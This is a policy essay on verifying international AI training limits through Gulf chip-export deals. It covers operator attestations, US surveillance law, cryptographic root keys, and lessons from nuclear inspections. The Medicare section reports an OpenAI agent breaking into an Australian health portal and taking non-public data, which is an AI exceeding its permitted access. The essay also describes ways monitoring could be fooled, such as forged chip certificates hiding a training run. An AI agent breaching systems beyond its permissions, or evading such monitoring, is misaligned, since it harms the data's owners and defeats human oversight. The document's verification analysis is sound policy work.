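American export law briefly took the size of a training run into account. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the rule used a training-compute threshold to decide which models to control. BIS never enforced the rule, and Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 repeal removed the control on model weights. That control applied to sending weights abroad, so it would have given BIS little information about what a foreign data centre was training. The anti-clustering software in the withdrawn March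 2026 draft would have come closer to a limit on training.

### Counting chips as the first layer

Supporters of the Gulf deals could reply that a verifier must know where the chips are before it can check what they do. The main treaty proposals support this view. Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips and then check for large training runs, and MIRI's draft follows the same order. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and argue that whether verification works at all depends on hidden chips.

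An inspector could check some limits mostly by counting chips. Miotti and colleagues would cap the speed of a cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and Aguirre at 10²⁰, and both would also cap the total size of a run. If the speed caps apply to the chips' maximum 16-bit speed, they equal about 4,000 and 40,000 GB300s. To check such a cap, an inspector could count the chips and make sure that no fast cables connect them to another site. On the same assumption about speed, one cluster with all of G42's approved chips would run at almost nine times the lower cap and slightly below the higher one.

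Counting chips is also enough for a very small site. MIRI's draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody has to examine their workload. Counting is no longer enough if owners can link many small sites, because a thousand of them working together efficiently would reach that total in less than two days.

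For a cluster of 35,000 GB300s and a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, the chip count shows only that a violation is possible. Reports of chip-hours would narrow the list of customers who could have violated the limit. To find out whether any of them did, the verifier needs the declarations, sensors and re-runs, and better inventories will not make those available any sooner. Scher and Thiergart want work on FlexHEGs and trusted data centres to start early because both take years to develop. If the United States and its Gulf partners spent those years improving only their chip counts, a treaty body would know which buildings to monitor but would still have no reliable way to verify training inside them.

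## Whether other governments can believe American cloud operators

The company that runs a data centre is in the best position to declare training jobs, save the files and read the power meters. In the Gulf, that company will often be American. Under operator custody, governments therefore learn what happened mainly from the company's attestations, which are statements about the chips and their use. The company can include an attestation in a monthly report, or a chip can generate one with a cryptographic key.

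How much an attestation reassures a government depends on what that government thinks of the company. Suppose officials in Washington and Beijing both see a 10% chance that an American developer is running a forbidden training run in Abu Dhabi. The American operator then reports that there is no such run. Washington thinks the operator would conceal a real violation one time in ten, while Beijing thinks it would do so nine times in ten. If an operator with nothing to hide always gives a clean report, the chance of a violation after the report is:

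Washington: (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

Beijing: (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9.1%

The report has removed most of the US government's doubt but hardly any of China's. The numbers are invented, but the gap would exist even if China weren't paranoid, because the US can punish the operator and demand its records and China can't. The EU and Brazil would probably fall in between, since they can penalise an American company's local business but can't see inside a data centre in Abu Dhabi any better than China can.

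### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

A BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 reflects the agency's own judgement of who deserves trust. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts shipments if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Time limit | Basis of approval |
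|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | None stated | Named in the rule as companies with American headquarters |
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry | None stated | Named in the rule, which excludes state-owned companies |
| G42 and Core42, another Abu Dhabi computing company | 6 April 2027 | Named in the rule; to stay approved, they must become American companies or apply |
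| Other companies | Depends on the decision | An advisory opinion from BIS, case by case |

The terms of approval depend mostly on a company's nationality. Microsoft's approval covers its Emirati subsidiaries and has no end date. G42 says it developed its security rules under the guidance of both governments, but its approval expires after 270 days unless it changes nationality or applies again. If G42 applies again, its conduct matters more, because BIS then considers a company's "compliance capabilities and track record". The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

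EnterpriseAM points out that the rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. June Park, a political economist it interviewed, says it could mean moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent company or changing the shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring. If G42 did become American, its chips, staff and buildings could stay the same. Washington would have more legal power over the company, which would give US officials more reason to believe it and Chinese officials less.

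The rule also does not require anyone to admit inspectors or report on customers. Other American end-use controls still apply, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but a third state seeking evidence about the data centres would find only a list of approved names. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the amended regulation lifts the licence requirement only for the less powerful of two classes of chip. For the more powerful class, the exemption is only a statement in the rule's introduction about what BIS will enforce, which BIS could presumably change without amending the regulation.

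### What operators can see and what they could lose

A foreign government deciding whether to believe an operator would want to know whether the operator can observe the fact in question, whether it would lose anything by lying, whether anyone can check its statement, and whether it is free to speak.

Hyperscalers are very good at observing physical facts such as chip numbers and electricity use. They know much less about what customers run, partly because they designed their services that way. In May 2026 a French parliamentary inquiry questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) under oath. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Arnaud David of AWS testified that the company does not know how customers use its services. His colleague Julien Lépine said AWS's Nitro security hardware prevents its own staff from reaching customers' data. Corine de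 Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said Microsoft could not hand over data if the customer alone held the encryption keys.

These answers were meant to reassure French deputies, who were worried about leaks, but they would concern a treaty inspector, because an operator that cannot read a customer's program cannot confirm what the program does. The operator could still report chip-hours, power use and network traffic, but a determined customer can disguise these.

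An operator running its own work knows exactly what that work is, but its attestation is then about its own conduct. Most of the eight American companies on the UAE list train AI models, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. If one of them broke a treaty's limit in its own data centre, the same company would be attesting to what ran there.

An American company that lies to Washington risks prosecution and the loss of its access to foreign sites, but it risks much less by lying to Beijing. The Chinese government could retaliate against a company with large sales in China, such as Apple, but it would have to discover the lie first. The European Union has more influence because American companies earn so much there. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the French inquiry, put the combined European cloud market share of AWS, Microsoft and Google at 70%. If European customers learned that one of these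 companies had signed false declarations, many would have a reason to leave.

The companies also have money at stake in the Gulf sites. Microsoft would be vouching for the conduct of G42, which it partly owns. According to EnterpriseAM, OpenAI and Oracle are helping to build Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project, and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX has backed both OpenAI and xAI. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf". He offered this as a reason to expect the deals to survive a change of politics in Washington, but it should also make a verifier cautious, because an operator that reported a serious violation could lose a customer, a business partner and an investor at once. A chip supplier likewise stands to lose sales if it finds wrongdoing at a customer like Megaspeed.

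American supervision of the operators may not reassure other governments either. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto venture, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. They have not proved that it did, but a foreign government could still ask for evidence from somebody other than BIS.

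### American law and the freedom to speak

Even an honest, well-informed operator that fears being caught could be unable to tell a foreign government everything. Two American laws cause most of the concern. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025) explains that the CLOUD Act allows the US government to demand communications and records that a provider controls, even if they are stored abroad. The government needs a judge's warrant and reasonable grounds to think the information is evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows US authorities to collect foreigners' personal data from US-based cloud providers without a warrant, even if the data is on servers in other countries.

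As Richard describes the two laws, they could give the US government an operator's records about a foreign customer and bar the operator from telling anyone. Both possibilities are problems for a treaty, although neither law requires a company to make false statements.

The French inquiry ran into this second problem. Latombe asked the companies whether they gave US agencies information under Section 702. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google replied that American law did not let the company discuss it. Google's transparency report gives only a broad range, such as 0 to 500, and he said the company's French staff knew nothing more precise. David said that AWS had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States, and that its published reports covered secret requests too. De Bilbao offered to send Microsoft's report and said she was not a specialist.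 Latombe said he did not see how a company could publish an exact count when some of the requests were secret.

All of them may have told the truth, since the companies have different customers and AWS may never have had to hand over such data. But the deputies could not find out, because a range of 0 to 500 orders could mean none or hundreds. The Google answer also shows the limits of questioning local staff. If head office had never mentioned a secret order to a site manager in Abu Dhabi, the manager could sincerely deny that one existed.

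Suppose a treaty required each operator to sign a monthly statement that it had declared every large job. If a US agency ran a classified training job on the operator's chips, the staff who knew about it could not lawfully tell a foreign inspector. The company would have to sign a false statement, break American law by disclosing the job, or stop signing. Stopping after years of signatures would alert the inspectors, but it is unclear whether an American court could order the company to keep signing.

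A Chinese operator would not solve the problem. Richard notes that China's intelligence law requires companies to support the country's intelligence services at home and abroad, so Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese cloud company that Beijing has about Microsoft.

At least one government treats the operators as part of the American war effort. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because the site "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military", according to EnterpriseAM. The Guard is a party to the conflict, but Amazon's word about a cluster will not satisfy a government that believes the claim.

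### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

Microsoft made the best-known admission about American law. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). The senators asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. PPC Land reports that he could not. ActuIA quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

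Carniaux described what the law could require, and his testimony does not show that Microsoft had handed over any French government data. Eleven months later, de Bilbao told the National Assembly inquiry that Microsoft never had. She said the company challenged requests for data in court, had won a case over a FISA order, and had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. But when the deputy Cyrielle Chatelain asked what Microsoft would do after losing its last appeal, de Bilbao did not answer directly. Google's representative said his company obeyed judges in every country where it operated.

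A binding order from an American court would override any promise of openness or secrecy that Microsoft made to a foreign government about treaty declarations, just as it would override a promise about a customer's emails. The French state has already reached this conclusion about its most sensitive data. The summary of the French Senate inquiry's report, *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, calls the decision to host the national health data platform with Microsoft a clear error and possibly a political failing. If France, an American ally, won't rely on Microsoft's assurances about health records, China is unlikely to rely on its assurances about military rivals' training runs.

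The hearing also gives some reason to trust the operators. Carniaux made his admission to a foreign parliament even though it was bad for Microsoft's business. France could put him under oath because Microsoft has an office and staff there. A host state could likewise put an operator's local managers under oath, but a third state could not.

Latombe said Microsoft had dismissed an employee days after he testified to the Senate. De Bilbao, who took the question to be about Carniaux, swore that his departure had nothing to do with the hearing. Even if she is right, other employees may hesitate to speak openly, so a treaty that depends on their answers may need to protect their jobs.

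### The Medicare disclosure

An incident in Australia shows how an AI company behaved when it had bad news for a foreign government. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

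OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after discovering it. It emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

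Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). So until OpenAI emailed, the Australian government had depended entirely on the company that caused the incident to find and report it.

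OpenAI is one of the eight American companies on the UAE list, but it is a developer, not a hyperscaler, so the case is weak evidence of how Microsoft or Oracle would report on a customer. The case also involved a break-in rather than a training run, and no treaty set a deadline. OpenAI did not hide what it had found. It sent a technical description, offered to brief the agency and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

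The delay is more relevant. A company that discovers a problem wants to understand it before telling a government, and its lawyers will usually want the same. But in 29 days, the example cluster of 35,000 GB300s could perform nearly nine times the 10²⁵ FLOP limit in some treaty proposals. A treaty would need to require a first warning within hours and a full explanation later, and to name an office, staffed at night, to receive the warnings. Operators and host governments could practise this under the Gulf deals by running drills and measuring how long each warning took to reach somebody who could act.

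### Who holds the root key

Cryptographic attestation is meant to let a verifier rely on a chip's signature instead of a company's word. As in a location check, the verifier sends the chip a random number to sign with its private key, but here the chip also signs fingerprints of the software it has loaded. The verifier compares these fingerprints with a list of approved software. To check the signature, the verifier relies on a certificate, the manufacturer's signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

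The verifier also has to check that the certificate is real, which it does with the root key, a master key to which every certificate's signature can be traced. For Nvidia's chips, Nvidia holds the private half of that key. Whoever controls it could issue a certificate for a chip that does not exist. An ordinary computer could then sign reports that 1,000 GB300s were running a chat service while the real chips trained a model, and every signature would pass the verifier's checks. Nvidia also approves the chips' low-level software, so it could approve a version that gives false fingerprints.

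Nothing public suggests that Nvidia has done either, and getting caught would do enormous damage to its business. But Nvidia is also an American company subject to American law, so a government that doubts Microsoft because Washington could pressure it has the same reason to doubt Nvidia.

Some data-centre operators design their own chips. Google told the French deputies that it was on the eighth generation of its own chips, and AWS designed its Nitro hardware. If such a company keeps the root key for its hardware, a chip's signature adds little independent support to the company's claims.

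Attestation is much more useful against a dishonest site owner. If staff at G42 altered the software on a rack, the fingerprints would stop matching, and neither BIS nor Microsoft would have to rely on G42's word. This suits the Gulf deals because BIS trusts Nvidia more than it trusts the buyer. Rival governments, however, disagree about whether the manufacturer can be trusted.

### The case for relying on hyperscalers

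It would still be unwise for a treaty body to work without the operators. Their engineers know what a healthy cluster looks like, and the companies already keep records of customers' bills, staff access, repairs and network faults. Lépine said that AWS's security systems analyse 400 trillion network flows a day. A small international staff could not build an equivalent system soon, and would probably need the operators' help to interpret the data.

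Ordinary business records are also harder to fake than a special report. A cloud company uses them to charge customers, pay for electricity and order spare parts. To hide a large training run, it would have to falsify all of these records consistently, with help from people in several departments. Any of those people might later talk to a journalist, a prosecutor or a new employer.

Legal liability also makes operators' statements more credible, although for now it mainly protects Americans. An operator that makes a false statement to BIS can be prosecuted in the United States, but making one to the Brazilian government about a site in Abu Dhabi might not break any law that Brazil could enforce. The Microsoft–G42 agreement is a partial precedent for fixing this, because the two companies agreed to settle disputes through arbitration in London. Operators could agree to let a similar neutral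 forum penalise them for false declarations to a treaty body.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. A host-state company such as G42 would be vouching for its own country's project, and new international staff would lack experience. A hyperscaler is most useful as a source of detailed records that others can check.

### Making the evidence less dependent on one company

Outside auditors could do some of the testing by comparing a random selection of declared jobs with bills, access logs and electricity readings. An auditor hired by the operator has a reason to be lenient, so a treaty body should choose the auditor and the sample. The auditors would also need access to secret jobs, or at least the right to record that the operator had refused it.

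France has gone beyond auditing by changing who operates the technology. Its SecNumCloud certificate requires protection from foreign laws as well as technical security. Thales, a French defence company, runs a certified cloud called S3NS on Google's technology. Google told the inquiry that it has only an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. Orange and Capgemini created a similar company, Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology.

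These arrangements show that American software can run without an American operator, but they are slow to set up and expensive. Google's representative said S3NS took five years to produce a working service. Richard reports that certified services cost about 25% to 40% more than the same provider's uncertified ones. In the Gulf, replacing the American operator would also remove the main reason Washington trusts the site.

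With a host co-signature, the operator would keep its role, but it and a host-state agency would each check the log and sign its latest fingerprint every day. Falsifying the log would then require both parties to be dishonest, or one to deceive the other. But the UAE and the American companies both want the data centres to succeed, so they might cooperate to hide a violation. Beijing would have more reason to trust the second signature if it came from a state with no stake in the site.

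Joint inspection could reduce the dependence on Nvidia. Each side would pick chips at random from a delivery, take some apart in its own laboratory and compare them with the published design. Inspectors from both sides could then watch the remaining chips create new keys, and the inspectors would enter those keys in a shared register. Nvidia could no longer add nonexistent chips to that register, but its software would still handle the keys, so the inspectors would need to examine the software too. Microsoft already lets France's cybersecurity agency read some of its source code, but rival governments would need to see all the code that produces an attestation and confirm that the chips were running it.

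Several kinds of evidence are better than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose the operator's logs, a power meter and a re-run of sampled work would each miss a violation 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 2.7%

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the operator has tampered with all three:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 ≈ 12%

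A fourth check controlled by the same operator would lower this only to about 11%. Having someone else control the meter or the re-runs would help far more. The electricity company could read the meter, the treaty body could choose and repeat the sampled work, and employees could report violations directly to inspectors.

The records also need to be stored outside the operator's building. Two AWS facilities in the UAE were hit in March 2026, and in September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there, according to EnterpriseAM. If a treaty body's only copy of the logs were in such a building, an attack could destroy years of evidence. Estonia keeps copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's approval. A treaty body could store encrypted logs on similar terms in a country that neither the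 operator nor its rivals control.

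## Working relations between officials and engineers

Early warnings, drills and co-signed logs depend on people who already know whom to call. A trusted channel is a standing route through which two sides exchange sensitive information, resolve doubts and report incidents. Each side trusts that its messages will reach somebody who can act on them and that the other side won't misuse what it learns. The two sides don't have to be friendly to set one up, as Washington and Moscow showed when they established a direct line in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Even allies can lack such a channel. Australia is a close ally of the United States, but OpenAI sent its Medicare warning to a mailbox for public tip-offs.

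Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency occurs. Routine contact makes officials more likely to recognise a strange inventory correction, because they will have read many ordinary ones.

### Channels in the Gulf deals

| Element | What is documented | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
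| Named contacts | BIS has an export control officer in the UAE | Who answers for G42, Humain or the host governments |
| Working groups | A US–UAE group first met in March 2026 | Its members, minutes and schedule |
| Incident reports | Nothing | Whether companies must report incidents, and how fast |
| Regular reviews | A Microsoft–G42 committee should meet quarterly; G42's exemption ends in April 2027 unless it qualifies to keep it | What any review has found |

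The UAE Embassy describes "a framework of interlocking commitments" but names no contact point, incident procedure or timetable for reviews. Some of these may exist in secret. A government has good reasons not to publish an official's phone number, but publishing a rule that companies must report a missing server rack within 24 hours would not help a smuggler.

The closest working relations are probably between companies. The embassy quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as saying in January 2026 that his company had spent over two years proving itself to its American counterparts. He named Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Cisco, but no government office. If the people who know how to settle a discrepancy in Abu Dhabi work for Microsoft and G42, a treaty body could hire some of them or pay for their advice, but it could not take over their working relationship.

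### Whether trust in the UAE rests on compliance

The embassy quotes BIS as granting the UAE better export status in July 2026 "in recognition of the UAE's status as a US Major Defense Partner" and its support for American national security interests. BIS also cited the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion, but that commitment concerns future conduct and doesn't show that BIS had checked the UAE's past conduct and found it good. If compliance had earned the UAE its better status, other states could hope to earn the same treatment by keeping similar promises.

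The timing also suggests that compliance was not the main reason for the upgrade, which came only two months after the UAE confirmed its first delivery. Saudi Arabia's chips began arriving earlier, so it had probably had longer to build a record under the November approvals, yet it got no upgrade. This comparison isn't conclusive, because Microsoft had brought chips into the UAE under earlier licences, and BIS may know of good conduct in Abu Dhabi or problems in Riyadh that it has not made public.

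Other explanations are financial and political. Just Security says the Commerce Department reportedly authorised the earlier sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. In autumn 2025, AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* had raised the possibility of extra investment conditions. Just Security thinks the administration probably also wanted to reward the UAE for its vocal support in the war with Iran. It found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia, although Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned.

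Just Security also argues that the upgrade left the US government with less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. Washington could have built trust through compliance by relaxing the limits on quantity but still requiring reports, which would have given it more evidence each year. The upgrade instead freed the UAE from licence conditions, so later American confidence in G42 will depend more on voluntary disclosure, such as the company's pilot tracking system. A treaty body could not rely on the same basis for trust, because many of its members would have no defence partnership with one another and no investments to offer.

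### What nuclear engineers built together

Nuclear weapons experts have dealt with a similar problem, where a state had to prove something about an object without revealing its details.

American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. The US government feared that thieves would take plutonium or enriched uranium from poorly guarded Russian sites. From 1994 the laboratories signed contracts directly with each other, and their engineers installed tamper-evident seals, computerised inventories, and radiation detectors at gates. Russian staff used the equipment in their daily work. The cooperation survived several political crises, but Russia stopped most of it at the end of 2014, during the confrontation over Ukraine.

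The American and Russian governments both wanted to stop theft, much as Washington and Abu Dhabi can both say they want to stop diversion. Checking disarmament was harder, and laboratories in both countries worked on ways to confirm that a sealed container held a weapon component without revealing its design. In August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors such a system working on a real plutonium component, but no treaty adopted it.

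The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors come from many countries. The United States and Russia had declared some of their weapons material surplus and wanted the agency to confirm that the material stayed out of new weapons. But the shape and exact composition of the pieces were secret.

The engineers' answer was an information barrier. The operator puts the sealed container into a closed instrument, where detectors measure its radiation. A simple computer compares the readings with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium and a mix of isotopes typical of weapons. The inspector sees only a green or a red light.

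By the end of the initiative, the three partners had developed this method and drafted a model legal agreement. Neither government signed the agreement or put weapons material under it. Both countries had new presidents by then, and their administrations had little interest in finishing the work.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began the UK–Norway Initiative to study whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify that another state had dismantled a warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help such a state make nuclear weapons, so British experts could not show Norwegians a warhead's design. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the state with the weapon and British experts played the inspectors, using a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. The two countries also jointly designed and built an information barrier.

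Britain and Norway's work fed into later exercises with Sweden and the United States, but nobody has used it to verify the dismantling of a warhead under a treaty. It is also weak evidence about how rivals would work together, since both countries are in NATO. It does show that a state can take part in an inspection, and even help design the equipment, without receiving the secret that the equipment protects. A Brazilian inspector could similarly help check an AI training run without seeing the model's weights.

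### Joint design or repeated inspection

Both the host and the inspector have to trust an information barrier. The host worries that the instrument secretly records its measurements, while the inspector worries that it always shows a pass. Neither would accept an instrument that the other had built alone. If they agree on a design, they can make several copies and pick one at random.

Suppose the host builds ten copies. The inspector picks one at random for the real measurement and five others to take apart at home, and the host examines the remaining four for hidden transmitters. If the host has rigged a single copy, the inspector has a 10% chance of using it. If it has rigged two, the chance that the inspector uses one and does not find the other is:

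2/10 × 4/9 ≈ 8.9%

The 4/9 is the chance that the second rigged copy is among the four the inspector leaves behind. Rigging more copies only lowers the host's chance of success, so that chance can never exceed 10%, as long as the inspector can recognise a rigged copy by taking it apart. The procedure works even if each side expects the other to cheat.

Both sides would also have to trust the sensors, network taps and trusted cluster proposed for verifying training. For these tools, joint design matters more than any number of inspections by one side, because even years of visits to Abu Dhabi by BIS officers would give Chinese engineers no reason to trust an American sensor.

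Repeated inspection matters more for simple counts. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases more than 300 times between 2011 and 2020 to check missiles, bombers and warheads, even as relations became much worse. The inspectors needed little secret technology, and repetition gave both sides trained staff and a settled procedure for disputes. But the two governments had negotiated the rules together, and each inspected the other. Visits to the Gulf by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could provide practice in counting, but the rules would not be jointly agreed unless Washington let the host government help write them.

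A good verification method may go unused. The Trilateral Initiative had capable engineers and a plausible design, but it ended without an inspection. Harack and colleagues argue, more hopefully, that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the political options and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Leaders have to want an agreement, but if engineers wait for them to decide before starting work, the opportunity may pass before any equipment is ready.

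G42 says both governments guided its security rules, which makes them the closest thing to joint design in the Gulf. But it is always the United States that checks the UAE's compliance. Harack and colleagues note that some agreements require states to prove their own compliance and check that of others at the same time. An exercise on the UK–Norway model could give American operators practice in proving compliance by letting Emirati officials inspect a Microsoft hall in the United States under agreed rules. There are no public plans for such an exercise.

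### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China are trying to set up a channel for discussing AI without first establishing friendly relations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at an earlier attempt, in Switzerland in 2024, dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

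On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Within a week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the technology "SI", for super intelligence, while China's State Council called it AI, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

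Most practical questions remained open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu asking whether the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

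Some Chinese participants appear to want firm rules. People close to the Chinese negotiating team told Yuyuan Tantian, for its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that the November talks would take up specific problems. The commentary lists which events each side should report, how quickly, what information it should share, and what should follow if it fails to report. It also notes that without reports, nobody can build a record of past cases and learn how the risks are changing. Such a record would also be useful to a treaty body.

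Companies would have to supply much of the information for a US-China AI incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably dedicated technical staff. He expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes that the private sector was not involved in the proposed system. If an American laboratory took as long to report an incident as OpenAI did over Medicare, the warning would reach Beijing months late, however well staffed the channel was.

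Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. By early December, neither government appeared to have confirmed that it took place. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami later in December.

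A dispute over another issue could also disrupt the channel. Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023, but used it little. The next dispute could be over chips. Bessent leads the dialogue with China, and his department also directed and wrote the November rule on remote access together with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Beijing called the tighter curbs "economic coercion", WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports.

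There is no public evidence that lessons from the Gulf feed into the channel. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the September talks. Keeping the subjects apart may have been necessary, given what happened in Switzerland, but it also leaves Gulf monitoring off the agenda. The reports BIS is known to want are about chips and customers, while the channel is about the behaviour of AI models.

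The two subjects overlap on one question. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The accused government would need to produce the agent's logs and show that nobody had rewritten them since the incident, because a phone call would not be enough. G42's proposed cryptographic records are an attempt to provide this kind of evidence. If outside testers confirmed that the records work, American officials could offer the method to their Chinese counterparts, and engineers from both countries could build a version that neither side controlled.

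## The objection that the monitoring is unequal

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors had the same rights in each other's country. The public terms of the Gulf deals give Emirati officials no right to count chips in Virginia. The American rules of November 2026 also make it easier to sell chips to American companies than to local ones in five other countries.

Discrimination here means giving different duties to parties that are alike in the respects that matter. Sending more inspectors to a site with 100,000 chips than to one with 1,000 is not discriminatory, because the larger site can train a larger model. Which respects matter depends on the purpose of the monitoring. If the aim is to keep chips away from China, it matters whether BIS can punish a company that breaks its promises. If the aim is to enforce a limit on training, a Singaporean company and an American one with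 identical clusters are alike, because either could train the same model. A difference in duties that BIS can justify today could therefore be discriminatory under a treaty.

There are three separate complaints. The United States monitors others but nobody monitors the United States. Washington ranks its partners by political closeness. American operators are exempt in countries where local operators need licences. All three support the same argument:

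1. American rules give different duties to different states and companies.
2. Those states and companies are alike in the respects that matter.
3. Governments will not join a treaty that treats them this way.

If the premises are true, a treaty body would have to leave the unequal parts of the American system behind.

### Licences for five countries

Duties almost certainly differ under the rule on remote access. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS decides case by case. National Law Review reports that BIS considers American security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according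 to A&O Shearman.

Suppose an American cloud company and a Singaporean one each rent a data-centre hall in Singapore and order 1,000 GB300s. The American company's supplier can ship immediately and report the sale to BIS by the first business day of the next month. The Singaporean company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait. A Japanese company's supplier would also have to do this for a hall in Singapore, even though Japan is not on the list, because only companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the result as a "two-tier operating environment".

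The exemption covers only the purchase. Either company would still need permission to rent a large cluster to a Chinese customer, and WilmerHale points out that this control has no exception for data centres that American companies operate abroad.

The rule does exclude chips installed in the United States, because they have not been exported, as National Law Review explains. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* says Chinese companies can therefore still lease data centres in the United States, though it expresses doubt that the hyperscalers would take the risk. A Malaysian official could still ask why this rule requires a licence to rent a cluster in Johor to a Chinese company, but not a cluster in Virginia.

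### The country tiers of January 2025

The Biden administration had ranked countries more openly in its AI Diffusion Rule. The White House announced in January 2025 that 18 "key allies and partners" could buy chips without restriction. Most other countries faced a cap equivalent to 50,000 advanced chips each, not counting small orders or purchases by approved companies. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

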